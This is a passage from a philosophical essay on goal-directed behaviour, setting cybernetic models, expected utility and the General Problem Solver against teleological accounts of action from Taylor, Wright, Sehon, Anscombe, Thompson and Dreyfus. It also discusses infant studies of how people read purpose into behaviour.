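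If the matches cannot guide his search, a stored description of them would explain why he opens drawers, ignores the pencils and would stop if he found a matchbox. He compares what he sees with the description and carries on until something fits. The description is there whether or not the matches are, just as the heater's set point is there while the room is cold. Umpleby's entry on the Principia Cybernetica Web extends this idea to all organisms. On that account, an organism has one inner model of how things are and another of how it would like them to be, and it acts to bring the first into line with the second.

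The objection doesn't prove that the man has such a description, since one could say that his search is directed at matches simply because finding matches would end it. That definition needs no actual matches and doesn't mention representations. But finding a lighter or getting a telephone call might also end the search, and only one of these would give him what he wanted. To tell them apart, a theorist is likely to look at what the man is checking for. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, notes that Taylor and Scheffler mainly attacked the "black box" assumptions of the 1943 paper and its use of the word "teleological", while both sides largely took the concept of feedback for granted. Their objections therefore leave room for a theory that describes a system's internal workings.

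The philosopher Andrew Woodfield later divided theories of goal-directed behaviour into externalist and internalist ones. Externalist theories hold that we can identify and explain such behaviour by its outward form alone, while internalist theories hold that we must also refer to processes inside the agent. The 1943 definition is externalist, and a theory that identifies goals with set points or stored descriptions is internalist.

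Ernest Nagel offered externalists a better test than the 1943 definition, based on two outward signs of goal-directed behaviour. Bedau examines both in detail in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Behaviour is plastic if it can reach the same state from different starting points or by different paths, and it is persistent if it adjusts to whatever threatens to prevent that state. The system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent water has both signs. The difficulty for this test is that a marble in a bowl has them too, since it rolls back to the bottom from any side.

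Bedau considers several extra conditions meant to exclude the marble. One requires the system to depend on at least two independent variables, but a pendulum on a rubber band meets it, because temperature changes its length while gravity pulls on it. Another requires two independent forces to restore the system, but a steel pendulum above a magnet meets that. Nagel proposed that the system's own structure must bring about the balance between disturbance and correction, as a steam engine's governor does only while it is connected to the engine. But the marble's return also depends on structure, since it no longer returns if someone smashes the bowl. Bedau concludes that these conditions leave out value. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, while the marble's rolling need not be good for anything.

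Internalists can also distinguish the heater from the marble by whether the target can be changed on its own. Someone can turn the heater's dial from 20 to 18 and leave everything else alone, but moving the marble's resting place requires tilting or reshaping the bowl. The marble has no separate target, which is why energy-landscape models, in which a system settles like a marble in a valley, appeal to people who deny that skill requires represented goals. The difference is one of degree, since the governor's target speed depends on its weights and linkages and is harder to isolate than the number on a dial.

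Outward signs can also suggest the wrong goal. The leaking room returns to 16 degrees whenever someone disturbs it, so an observer relying on plasticity and persistence would take 16 degrees to be the heater's goal. Bedau raises this problem for malfunctioning systems in general. An externalist can reply that the observer could discover the true target by plugging the leak and watching the room warm up. But she would have to know, or guess, that the leak was interfering with the heater and was not part of how it was meant to work.

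### Test, operate, test, exit

A heater uses feedback to correct a single quantity, but in their 1960 book *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram used feedback to describe sequences of different actions. They proposed replacing the reflex, in which a stimulus triggers a response, with a loop as the basic unit of behaviour. They named the loop TOTE for its four stages: test, operate, test, exit.

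The best-known example in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* is hammering a nail. The carpenter tests whether the head of the nail is flush with the wood. If it sticks up, he hammers and then tests again. When it is flush, he exits the loop and goes on to something else. Hammering is itself made up of two smaller loops, one that lifts the hammer when it is down and one that strikes when it is up.

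The carpenter's goal is stored in his test for whether a nail is flush. He only has to tell a flush head from a raised one, and does not have to picture a finished bookcase or even a finished nail in any detail. He can have the test before any nail is flush, and can use it again on the next nail. The test can also be wrong, for example if he mistakes a raised nail for a flush one in poor light and stops hammering without having achieved his goal.

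*Purposiveness of Human Behavior* (Castelfranchi, 2022) emphasises the order of events. In the control loop, the agent first compares the goal with the world, and a mismatch then makes him search for an action or activate one. Castelfranchi contrasts this with what he calls an anticipatory classifier, in which a condition triggers an action together with an expectation of its result. An experienced driver stops automatically at a red light and expects the car to slow when he brakes. He notices if it doesn't, but the light made him brake, not the expectation. A learner may brake because she has decided to stop. Both drivers represent the car slowing and may brake in the same way, but only the learner's representation causes the braking. On the standard view, only the learner fully qualifies as acting to fulfil a goal, because the represented goal must bring about the behaviour.

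Miller, Galanter and Pribram used the word "intention" for the uncompleted parts of a plan already being carried out. On this usage, a carpenter who has not yet picked up his hammer may have a plan but doesn't intend anything. It also implies that the traveller who has settled on Daytona Beach but done nothing about it doesn't intend to go there, which is hard to accept. But the plan, including its tests, can exist before the first action, so the theory still holds that plans come before action, even though intentions begin only when the activity does.

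### Getting a child to nursery school

The hammering loop already specifies what to do when the test fails. In harder problems, the agent knows what he wants but has to work out what to do. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of computer science and cognitive psychology, wrote the General Problem Solver with J. C. Shaw to model this kind of thinking. The program's main method was means-ends analysis.

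The program starts with a description of the present situation and a description of the goal. It then works as follows:

1. It compares the two descriptions and finds a difference between them.
2. It looks up an operation that tends to reduce that kind of difference.
3. If it can perform the operation, it does so and compares the descriptions again.
4. If some condition for the operation is missing, it makes that condition a new goal, called a subgoal, and starts again from the first step.

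Newell and Simon illustrated means-ends analysis with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance, which his car can change. But the car won't start because it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the people there don't know that he needs one. This is a problem of communication, so he telephones the shop.

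The heater reduces its error every time it acts, but the father's first action, calling the shop, doesn't bring his son any closer to the school. Someone who watched him dial would have no reason to connect the call with nursery school. To explain it, we have to trace his subgoals back from informing the shop to getting a battery, using the car and reaching the school. An externalist could watch the whole morning, but if the shop never answers, they will see no journey to school, even though the father called in order to get his son there.

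The goal here is a description, which makes it more flexible than a set point. The father can keep the same goal and call a taxi if the repair shop is closed, and he can use the goal again tomorrow. The goal can also be impossible. If the school shut down last week, he can't bring about the situation he describes, but the description can still lead him to make a phone call. He can also be wrong about the means, for instance if the battery is fine and the car is out of petrol.

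In means-ends analysis, the main goal comes before the whole activity, but subgoals can form during it, each before the step that serves it. The father has the goal of getting his son to school before he does anything. He acquires the goal of telephoning the shop only after finding that the car won't start, and he might have acquired it halfway down the drive. The program derives all its subgoals from the main goal it had at the start.

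### Choosing by expected utility

Both the loop and the problem solver have a goal that they either reach or fail to reach. People also have to choose between outcomes that are better or worse in several ways, without knowing which will come about. Expected utility theory deals with such choices by assigning each outcome a number, its utility, that measures how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all its possible outcomes *o*, of the probability of the outcome given the action multiplied by its utility:

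EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

A rational agent, on this theory, chooses an action whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any alternative.

Suppose the woman in the warm room can open the window or turn on a noisy fan. She gives a cool, quiet room a utility of 10, a cool but noisy room 6, and a warm room 0. Opening the window has a 0.5 chance of making the room cool and quiet, a 0.3 chance of making it cool but noisy because of traffic, and a 0.2 chance of leaving it warm because the outside air is too hot. The window's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 0, which is 6.8. The fan has a 0.9 chance of making the room cool but noisy and a 0.1 chance of leaving it warm, so its expected utility is only 5.4, and she should open the window.

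If her only goal were a cool room, we could give every cool outcome a utility of 1 and every warm one a utility of 0. Expected utility would then equal the probability of reaching the goal, which is 0.8 for the window and 0.9 for the fan, so she should choose the fan. A single goal like the problem solver's is therefore a special case of a utility function. Here it leaves out quiet, which made the window the better choice.

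The calculation needs utilities before it can begin. The theory takes them as given, and March directed his criticism of fixed preferences at this assumption. But the woman doesn't need to have decided anything in advance. She may have valued coolness and quiet for years and formed the aim of opening the window only by comparing the options. The theory requires her to evaluate outcomes before she chooses. If a goal is something the agent has already settled on, the priority claim requires more than that.

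A utility function can also include outcomes that the agent can't affect. Castelfranchi counts a sunny day as a goal that a person can only wait and hope for. If the chance of sun is the same whatever she does, and its value simply adds to that of the other outcomes, it raises the expected utility of every action by the same amount and doesn't affect her choice. So an outcome can have utility for an agent who doesn't pursue it. We also can't tell from the formula whether the utilities are inside the agent, since an economist may fit them to choices that people have already made. The formula supports the representation claim only if she, or some process in her, uses the utilities to choose.

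### Whose target it is

These models locate goals in different places. The table assumes that the system really does store and use what the model describes.

| | Heater | Hammering loop | Problem solver | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the goal sits** | The set point | The condition in the test | The goal description | The utility function |
| **If the outcome is absent** | The set point produces an error | The failed test leads to another blow | The description starts a search for means | The agent values outcomes that may never happen |
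| **What can be mistaken** | The thermometer reading | The result of the test | The description of the situation, or the beliefs about means | The probabilities |
| **How it can be reused** | After every disturbance | On the next nail | With different means, or as part of a larger plan | In every choice among the same outcomes |
| **Who supplies it** | The householder | The carpenter | The user sets the main goal and the program sets subgoals | The person choosing, or a machine's designer |

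Rosenblueth and colleagues called the target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" because reaching a goal is part of how it works. But people built it and chose what it should hit. Nahas reports the philosopher Hans Jonas's objection that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with carrying one out. Nahas agrees, and argues that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it. This argument applies easily to the heater, because the stored number 20 controls what the heater does, but a cold room is a problem only for the householder.

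Where a goal came from doesn't always settle whose it is. The General Problem Solver produces subgoals that its programmers may never have thought of, but only to reach a goal that somebody else gave it. Castelfranchi points out that many human goals also come from outside, as demands from norms and duties that people can adopt and intend to fulfil. A father who takes his son to school only because the law requires it still has the goal of getting him there.

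A process inside an agent can also maintain a target that isn't the agent's own goal. The woman's kidneys and muscles keep her blood at about 90 per cent water, a figure no designer chose. This regulation is good for her, so it also meets Bedau's condition about value. But she may never have heard of it, and it isn't what she is trying to do when she gets up to open the window.

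## Explaining by purpose without inner causes

The heater, the hammering loop and the General Problem Solver each store a target that helps cause what they do. Some philosophers accept that purposes explain intelligent actions but deny that these explanations work by reporting an inner cause. They claim that "to cool the room" explains why the woman opens the window, and that this explanation doesn't depend on finding a state in her that produced the movement. They can still accept that something relevant goes on in her head.

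### What a goal requires and what behaviour tends to produce

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor gave such explanations an exact form in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). Suppose that a beaver's dam springs a leak and the beaver pushes sticks and mud into the gap. Taylor would relate the behaviour, B, to a goal, G, which here is a deep pond:

B occurs because the animal and its surroundings are in a state in which G requires B.

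The beaver plugs the gap because water is running out and keeping the pond deep requires plugging the leak. This explanation cites a present fact, so it avoids the puzzle about future causes. The fact is also observable, because before the beaver moves, a naturalist can see the leak and work out what would keep the pond deep, without knowing anything about the beaver's brain. Taylor thought only research could show whether such laws are basic. If physiologists could explain every movement of the beaver by laws that don't involve what a goal requires, Taylor's law might still be true of beavers, but it would follow from those other laws.

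A goal rarely requires one particular action. The beaver could use mud alone, or build a second dam downstream. So the law needs a further principle to select among the possible means, for example that the animal uses the one that requires the least effort.

Mistakes cause more trouble for this kind of explanation. If a loudspeaker on an intact dam plays the noise of running water, and the beaver piles sticks on it, the law can't explain this, because the sticks aren't needed to keep the pond deep. For human action, Taylor appealed to the situation as the agent sees it, which may differ from the actual situation. This accounts for mistakes, but the explanation then depends on how things seem to the agent, which a causalist will say is an inner state.

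The American philosopher Larry Wright proposed a different analysis in *Teleological Explanations* (1976). An animal does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G and occurs because of that tendency. By this account, the beaver piles up sticks at the sound of running water because doing so tends to keep ponds deep. The tendency belongs to a kind of behaviour, so the beaver at the loudspeaker is still acting for the sake of a deep pond, even though its effort is wasted.

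Wright's "because" is causal. Beavers plug leaks today because plugging them kept ponds deep for their ancestors, much as plants bend toward light because bending helped their ancestors. His analysis therefore relies on causes but doesn't require a represented goal. It fits new actions less well. If the woman has never seen a window catch like this one, neither evolution nor her past successes can explain why she turns it to the left. The fact that turning it left tends to open the window could explain her movement if she noticed or guessed it, but then the explanation includes something about her mind.

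Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, denies that explaining an action by the agent's thoughts is more basic than explaining it by facts. For example, "Boris returned the jacket because he could not afford it" gives a fact about Boris's money as his reason. Most philosophers would say that Boris really returned it because he *thought* he could not afford it, a step Stout calls the "internalist shift". On his account, an action results from a causal process that adapts what it produces to whatever is in fact practically rational. Having an intention means that one would behave in certain ways in an indefinite number of hypothetical situations, so we can attribute intentions only because we can already recognise purposeful activity.

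Stout keeps causation because someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know what made it happen. He thinks Taylor's contemporary Melden, among others, gave up on causation too quickly. The hard case for Stout is one in which Boris misreads his bank statement and returns a jacket he could easily afford. The fact that would have justified returning it does not exist, so it is difficult to explain what he did without mentioning his mistake.

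### Mary's asparagus

George Wilson and Scott Sehon defend the stronger claim that explanations by purpose are not causal at all. *Wilson’s teleological alternative to causalism* reports Wilson's view that a person does something intentionally if and only if she does it in order to do something. Wilson suggests that Davidson would accept this as an early stage of his own theory and then analyse "in order to" by citing beliefs and desires that cause the action in the right way. *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge* also notes that Davidson's explanations are teleological in form. So both sides can agree that the woman pushed up the sash in order to cool the room, but Wilson thinks that no causal analysis captures what this means.

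Sehon calls his version teleological realism. He thinks the woman really is directing her behaviour at a cooler room, and that this is not just a convenient way to describe her. We identify her goal by looking for one that makes sense of what she does. The behaviour should be an appropriate way to reach the goal, given her circumstances and beliefs, and the goal should have some value from her point of view. Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, develops the second condition into a theory on which actions realise values. Sehon doesn't deny that people have beliefs and desires, only that we cite them as causes when we explain what people do.

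One of Sehon's arguments is that if these common-sense explanations were causal, they would reduce to physical science, and they do not. Stoutland replies in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation* that many are causal, but in a different sense from explanations in physics. Davidson would also reject the argument, because he held that reasons cause actions even though no strict law connects the two. The case for teleological realism therefore depends more on whether teleological realists can meet Davidson's challenge to say which of an agent's reasons she acted on.

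The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an answer that Guido Löhrer and Sehon gave in 2016. Mary eats some asparagus, which is both healthy and delicious, and either fact could have been her reason. Suppose she would not have eaten it if it had been unhealthy, but would have eaten it even if it had not been delicious. Then she ate it because it was healthy. By the same test, Larry went to Gus, the barber, for a haircut and not for cream soda, because he would have stayed at home if Gus had stopped cutting hair but still sold soda, and would have gone anyway if Gus had run out of soda.

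A causalist will ask what makes these claims about Mary true. Suppose a second diner knows the same facts and likes the same things, but is eating the asparagus for its taste. They look alike at the table, yet only Mary would stop eating if she heard that the asparagus was unhealthy. If only one of two similar glasses would shatter when dropped, we expect to find a difference in what they are made of. The causalist proposes that the diners differ because a desire for health is causing Mary to eat. Löhrer and Sehon say that the claims rest on the teleological structure of her action. This seems to restate that she is eating for her health, which is what we wanted to understand. Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, reports that critics have long accused non-causal accounts of lacking a positive thesis.

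The counterfactual test can also give the wrong answer. Suppose Mary is eating asparagus for her health, but likes it so much that she would have eaten it for the taste even if it had been unhealthy. The test would wrongly rule out health as her reason, because she would not have left the asparagus. The opposite problem arises with the scientist who reads the climber's intentions and works the climber's muscles to match. The climber passes the test, since his hands would have moved differently if he had wanted something else, yet he may not be acting at all.

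These cases are nearly as difficult for causalists. Reserve causes create the same problem for anyone who explains causation by what would have happened otherwise, and the scientist's interference is a problem for causal theories too. In *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, Löhrer (2006) describes a stalemate in which causalists cannot say in causal terms what makes a causal chain deviant, and their opponents have difficulty with counterfactual situations.

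I still expect Mary to differ internally from the other diner, which is a good reason to think her purpose has some causal basis. It is a weaker reason to accept the standard view, because the difference could be a readiness to stop eating if she heard certain news, rather than a state that represents a healthier Mary.

Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, suggests that what makes something the reason for an action may differ from one action to another. Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. She likes lilies, and she appreciates being given flowers of any kind. A Mentalist, in Butterfill's terms, thinks Ashwin's reason depends on the content of the belief he acts on. A Teleologist thinks it depends on which of these two facts about Sarah his action relies on when it succeeds in the normal way. The two could agree about Ashwin's reason in every situation and still disagree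 about what makes it his reason.

Butterfill thinks each theory fits some actions. A man who sees the last bus about to leave may start running without considering whether he hopes to reach it in time or to make the driver notice him and wait. He knows what he is running for, but he isn't aware of why running is a good way to get it. The Teleologist's account suits him. Another man might run because he has thought about the driver and expects him to wait, and the Mentalist's account suits that case.

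### The man at the pump

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe looked for purpose in how the things a person is doing fit together. Her main example is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Somebody has poisoned the source, and the people in the house are political leaders who are exterminating Jews and may be planning a world war. The poisoner has told the man about the poison and about the good he expects to come from the leaders' deaths.

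If we ask the man why he is moving his arm up and down, he can answer that he is working the pump. If we ask why he is doing that, he can say that he is filling the cistern, and if we ask why again, that he is poisoning the people in the house. Each answer describes the same movements more broadly and gives the purpose of the action we just asked about.

Anscombe held that an action is intentional under a description if the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for the agent's reason, applies to it under that description. The question does not apply if the agent didn't know he was doing it. A man working a pump may be clicking out a rhythm and casting a moving shadow on a rock, but if he hasn't noticed, he is doing neither intentionally. The question still applies if the answer is "for no particular reason", just as the question of how much money you have in your pocket still applies if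 the answer is "none".

None of the man's answers mentions a mental event that happened before he began to pump. Anscombe thought he also knows what he is doing without having to watch himself do it. She described such knowledge as "the cause of what it understands". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that she meant a formal cause, Aristotle's term for what makes a thing the kind of thing it is. On this view, the man's knowledge is part of what makes the movement of his arm a case of filling the cistern, rather than something that sets his arm moving.

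Anscombe also considers a man who says that he didn't care about the poison and was just doing his usual job for his pay. He makes the same movements and knows the same facts, but she holds that he does not poison the household intentionally. Other people can partly check his answer, for instance by seeing whether he does anything outside his usual job that helps the poison reach the household. Beyond that, she thinks, only he can say what he intended. Davidson's poisoner is a problem for this position because he may be sincerely wrong about his own motive. If agents can make such mistakes, their answers are evidence of their purposes but do not settle them.

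### Explaining an action by a larger action

Michael Thompson developed Anscombe's approach in *Life and Action* (2008). If someone asks a cook why she is breaking eggs, she can reply that she wants to make an omelette or that she is making one. A causalist considers the first reply more informative, because it names a state that could have caused her to break the eggs. Thompson thinks that the second reply is basic, and that we explain an action by placing it within a larger action already in progress.

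Thompson's argument starts from the fact that actions take time. Suppose a man pushes a stone across a yard to a wall. On the way, he intentionally pushes it to the halfway point because he is pushing it to the wall. He also pushes it a quarter of the way, and an eighth, for the same reason. We can explain his push along any stretch, however short, by the longer push that contains it, as long as he is still pushing the stone intentionally. Thompson concludes that every intentional action has parts that are themselves intentional actions, and that the whole explains the parts.

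An action in progress meets most of the conditions that led philosophers to put the goal inside the agent. It is present when the woman tugs at the sash, it is connected with the outcome, and it doesn't have to succeed. She can be opening the window when the sash sticks, just as a man can be crossing the road when a car hits him, even though he never gets across. The account is less natural if the air outside is hotter than the air inside. We would then rather say that she was trying to cool the room than that she was cooling it, so the causalist can still ask what trying consists in.

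Thompson's view removes the gap between having a goal and acting on it. In the standard story, something must lead from the woman's goal to her movements, and in the case of Davidson's climber this link goes wrong. For Thompson, having the goal is being engaged in an action, and the woman's movements are phases of that action. The climber's loosening grip is not intentional because it is not a phase of anything he is doing. A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2011) quotes Frederick Stoutland making a similar point about bodily activities such as running and skiing. He argues that to ski is not to cause one's skis to move, because the movements are parts of a structured activity that is more than their sum.

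But people often have intentions they have not yet acted on. The traveller who has decided to go to Daytona Beach may still be sitting in his armchair, with a goal but apparently no larger action in progress.

Thompson replies that an intention is already an early stage of the action. We say "I'm flying to Daytona on Friday" before leaving the house, and a traveller who turns down a dinner invitation for Friday is already doing something towards the trip. The wording is weak evidence, because we also say that a shop is closing on Friday when nobody has begun to close it. Turning down the invitation is better evidence, but the traveller would still intend to go if nobody had invited him. To cover that case, Thompson has to count being settled on a trip as a stage of the trip. This closes the gap between intention and action only by including in "action in progress" the state that causalists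 call an intention.

The objection is less damaging when the agent is already doing something. A cook who breaks eggs because she is making an omelette need not have formed a separate plan to break them, and saying that she also wanted to break them seems to add nothing. But she may also hum while she cooks, and humming isn't part of making the omelette. A complete theory would have to explain what makes breaking the eggs part of it, and causalists can again appeal to her desire for an omelette.

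### What infants expect

Explaining behaviour by its purpose might require thinking about the agent's mind. Developmental psychologists have looked for people who explain behaviour by purpose but don't yet think about the agent's mind, and infants are the obvious candidates. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) reported the experiment that began this research. The experiment used habituation, in which researchers show an infant the same event until her interest falls and then measure how long she looks at a changed version.

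*Teleological Stance* (Wik, 2021) describes an experiment in which twelve-month-olds watched an animation of a small circle and a large circle with a rectangle between them. Each circle swelled and shrank in turn. The small circle moved to the rectangle, went back, then jumped over it and touched the large circle. In the test, the rectangle was gone, and the infants saw the small circle either make the same jump or go straight to the large circle. A control group had watched the same jump, but with the rectangle behind the small circle, where it did not block the path.

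Infants who had seen the obstacle looked longer at the familiar jump than at the new straight path, as though the jump surprised them, even though infants usually look longer at what is new. The control group looked at both about equally. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, reviews this study with a later one that found the same pattern at nine months, and reports significant differences at both ages (p < 0.05 or better). *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility* reports a related test. When an animated figure made an unnecessary detour, 24 twelve-month-olds looked for 17.32 seconds on average, though their looking times varied widely (standard deviation 16.54 seconds). They looked longer than when the figure took a direct path, and the data were about 324 times more probable if infants expect efficient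 action than if they do not.

Wik's meta-analysis combined 15 papers covering 1,020 infants aged 3 to 15 months. Across 36 experimental conditions, the infants looked longer at the inefficient action by 0.43 standard deviations. The 17 control conditions showed no reliable difference. The effect is fairly small, and Wik found signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller.

Gergely and colleagues first concluded that infants take what Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Two of them later revised this view in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998), which compares two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" refers to an outcome, while "It wanted to be on the other side" refers to a state of the chicken. Csibra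 and Gergely propose that infants understand behaviour in the first way. An infant relates the jump to its end state and to the obstacle, and judges whether jumping is the most justifiable way to reach that end state in those circumstances. This is close to Taylor's law, with an added principle of efficiency that selects among the possible means.

Csibra and Gergely admit that their data can't rule out the original interpretation, because an infant who expects the circle to go straight might be using a shortcut that already presupposes desires. In favour of their own view, they point out that infants pass these tests well before the first reported signs that they attribute beliefs. Wik notes, however, that a later non-verbal experiment suggested that 15-month-olds understand false beliefs, which makes the gap much shorter. A follow-up study supports Csibra and Gergely's view better. Its animation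 hid how the small ball started moving, so someone might have thrown it, and 9- and 12-month-olds still expected it to take the efficient path. Infants who expect this of a ball that might have been thrown are less likely to be thinking about what it wants.

A more sceptical interpretation is that the infants don't reason about purposes at all. *Actions Seen through Babies’ Eyes* warns that low-level features of a display can easily bias looking times, and that learned associations may explain many findings about early social understanding. The control group helps to rule out the first problem, because it saw the same jump and the same test events. Associations are harder to rule out, since most infants of this age have often watched people go round obstacles and walk straight when nothing is in the way.

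Even on Csibra and Gergely's interpretation, the experiment concerns how people explain behaviour, not what produces it. The circles on the screen had no goals, represented or otherwise. If infants can see a purpose in the circles' movements without crediting them with desires, then an observer can explain behaviour by its purpose without assuming that the agent represents that purpose. It doesn't follow that a real agent could have purposes without desires.

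Csibra and Gergely also explain why children would later start to mention mental states. An explanation that uses only the actual situation fails when somebody acts on a false belief or is pretending. If the man opens kitchen drawers to look for matches when the house has none, no fact about the kitchen justifies his search. It makes sense once the child supposes that he thinks there are matches in the drawer. On this account, beliefs and desires extend an earlier way of explaining behaviour to cases of error and pretence, the same cases that troubled Taylor and Stout.

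### Describing goal-directedness before explaining it

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in action* that biologists should not build an inner cause into their descriptions of animals. Researchers often use "goal-directed" and "having a goal" interchangeably, and so assume an explanation of the behaviour when they describe it. A bird may build its nest by a fixed series of movements, by responding to the state of the half-built nest, or with the help of memory and learning. Biologists should investigate which of these happens, and philosophers should not decide in advance that only one counts as goal-directed. Similarly, some birds' songs follow a genetic programme and others are learned, so it would be a mistake to define goal-directedness by such a programme, as the biologist Ernst Mayr did.

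Hill and colleagues instead describe goal-directed actions as ones that can go right or wrong. An action may come too early or too late, be too weak or too strong, or be directed at the wrong object. They apply this even to blood clotting. Platelets, the cells that start a clot, react to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein exposed when a blood vessel is injured, rather than to the injury itself. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker for the injury. The same sequence on a fatty plaque can set off a clot when there is no wound, and the clot may block the artery. If the noise of running water is the beaver's marker for a leak, the loudspeaker misleads the beaver in the same way.

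Markers can also end an action. Food takes hours to reach an animal's tissues, so an animal that ate until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. In mammals, stomach stretching and other signals stop the meal long before then.

These cases weaken the argument that behaviour which can be mistaken must come from a represented goal. The standard view requires a state that represents the outcome, and no part of a platelet has to represent a wound that has stopped bleeding. One could argue that the platelet's reaction is itself a simple representation, since it can occur when there is no injury, but it would then represent the injury that normally triggers clotting, not the outcome.

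Hill and colleagues argue that in some cases an animal works toward an internal standard, and that its mistakes are departures from that standard. For example, a bird must finish its nest before any chick can test it, and a young songbird practises before its song has any use. The finished nest doesn't show whether the standard was a representation of the whole nest or a set of responses to each stage of building.

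## Skilled action without a represented goal

Skilled human action raises the same question as the bird's nest. A good tennis player returns a fast serve without seeming to think about the result beforehand. She may represent the result unconsciously, or she may only respond to each stage of the ball's approach. Philosophers who hold the second view reject the representation claim, and often the priority claim too.

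### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the view that a person acts intelligently only if she first thinks about what to do and then carries out her thoughts. He called this view the intellectualist legend. Ryle objected that thinking is also something people do well or badly. A chess player, for example, can think for ten minutes about the wrong move. If every intelligent act needed an intelligent act of thinking before it, that thinking would need more thinking before it, and so on, so nobody could begin to act intelligently.

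Ryle's regress argument refutes the view that all intelligent action comes from prior deliberation. It leaves the standard view mostly intact, because having a goal is a state, not a further act that one performs well or badly. The heater compares the room's temperature with its set point without any prior deliberation, so no regress begins. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who defended unconscious representations, similarly replied to Ryle in 1968 that a nervous system can follow instructions through operations so simple that they need no instructions of their own.

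Cappuccio and Wheeler, in *Ground-Level Intelligence*, describe a related regress that does threaten one kind of unconscious representation, the rule. A learner driver may have the rule that she should shift into second gear at ten miles an hour. But as Dreyfus notes in *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*, a car stalls if the driver shifts too soon on a hill. She could learn a second rule for when to apply the first, but then she would need to know when to apply the second. At some point she must respond to the strain in the engine without using a rule. This counts against the view that the mind consists entirely of rules. It doesn't show that she has no represented goal, since she may respond directly to the engine and still have in mind the house at the top of the hill.

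### Five stages of skill

Dreyfus (2002) argues in *Intelligence without representation* that adults who learn a skill from an instructor go through five stages. They start by following rules and gradually stop relying on them.

| Stage | The driver | The chess player |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Shifts gear when the speedometer shows a certain speed | Exchanges pieces whenever she captures more value than she loses |
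| Advanced beginner | Shifts up when the engine sounds as if it is racing | Attacks a weakened king's side, which she has learned to recognise from examples |
| Competent | Works out on an off-ramp that he is going too fast, then chooses between easing off and braking | Decides on a plan, such as attacking the king, and ignores what doesn't bear on it |
| Proficient | Feels at once that he is going too fast, but has to decide how hard to brake | Sees at once that she should attack, but has to calculate how |
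| Expert | Eases off and brakes without comparing alternatives | Sees the best move as well as the need for it |

Competent performers notice more than they can handle, so they choose a plan to narrow what they attend to, and they feel responsible when it fails. Dreyfus thinks nobody gets further without this emotional involvement, because success strengthens some responses and failure weakens others until increasingly fine distinctions between situations replace the rules. Herbert Simon and others estimated that an expert chess player remembers roughly 50,000 types of position. Dreyfus accepts that she can distinguish about that many but denies that she has to remember any of them, because her past games have changed how the board looks to her. He compares this to training an artificial neural network, which changes the strength of the network's connections and need not store any particular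 example.

This account still includes goals. The competent player plans to attack the king before she moves, as the priority claim requires. The proficient player and the expert both see what they have to achieve. Dreyfus therefore has to show that someone can see what needs doing without having an inner state that represents the result.

### The maximal grip

Dreyfus raises the objection to his own view that performers who learn from success and failure seem to need a representation of success to measure their results against. He answers with Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea, from *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), that people and higher animals tend towards a "maximal grip" on their situation. Someone looking at a painting steps back if she is too close to take in the whole and moves forward if she can't make out the parts. She doesn't have to know the best distance in advance, as long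 as she senses whether her view is getting better or worse.

Dreyfus's main example is a tennis swing. A beginner tries to watch the ball and keep the racket perpendicular to the court. An expert absorbed in the game feels her arm go up and the racket move to the right angle, as though the court, the running opponent and the oncoming ball were drawing the stroke out of her. When something is slightly off, she feels a tension, and her movement relieves it. Dreyfus says she couldn't represent the final arrangement of body and racket even if she wanted to, because she doesn't know exactly what she does when she returns the ball.

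Merleau-Ponty used the analogy of a soap bubble to explain how skilled action can reach a goal without representing it. The bubble starts as a deformed film, and each bit of soap responds to the forces on it. The film becomes a sphere, although nothing in it represents a sphere and the final shape plays no causal role in the process.

The bubble shows that a process can reliably reach an end state without representing it, but tennis may not be such a process. Dreyfus's remark about the racket shows at most that the player doesn't represent its exact angle. The standard view doesn't require her to, since she could represent the ball landing in the far corner and leave the angle to her training. A bubble also has only one shape to settle into, whereas a player may return the same serve differently after her coach tells her to aim at her opponent's backhand. Some state of the player has to account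 for the change, and a represented aim is an obvious candidate.

### What Dreyfus and Searle disagree about

Dreyfus presents his view as a reply to Searle's account of intention-in-action, which he reads as setting two requirements. The first is logical and says that an action must have conditions of satisfaction. The second is about experience and says that the agent must have these conditions in mind as a goal or, if the goal is unconscious, must be able to bring it to mind.

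Dreyfus accepts a minimal version of the logical requirement. Both philosophers can say that a tennis stroke succeeds if the ball lands in the court. But Dreyfus denies that the player must represent this condition for it to govern her stroke. He says skilled activity can be "purposive without the agent entertaining a purpose".

Searle and Dreyfus also disagree about what it is like to act. Searle thought that raising an arm differs from having an electrode in the brain raise it because the person raising it experiences their intention causing the movement. Dreyfus replies that the tennis player and the electrode's victim both experience their movements passively, but in different ways. The electrode compels its victim, whereas the player lets the situation move her and could stop if she chose. She resembles Frankfurt's coasting driver in this respect, and the causalist can give the same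 reply, because a player who would stop on seeing that the ball was going out still seems to have some purpose.

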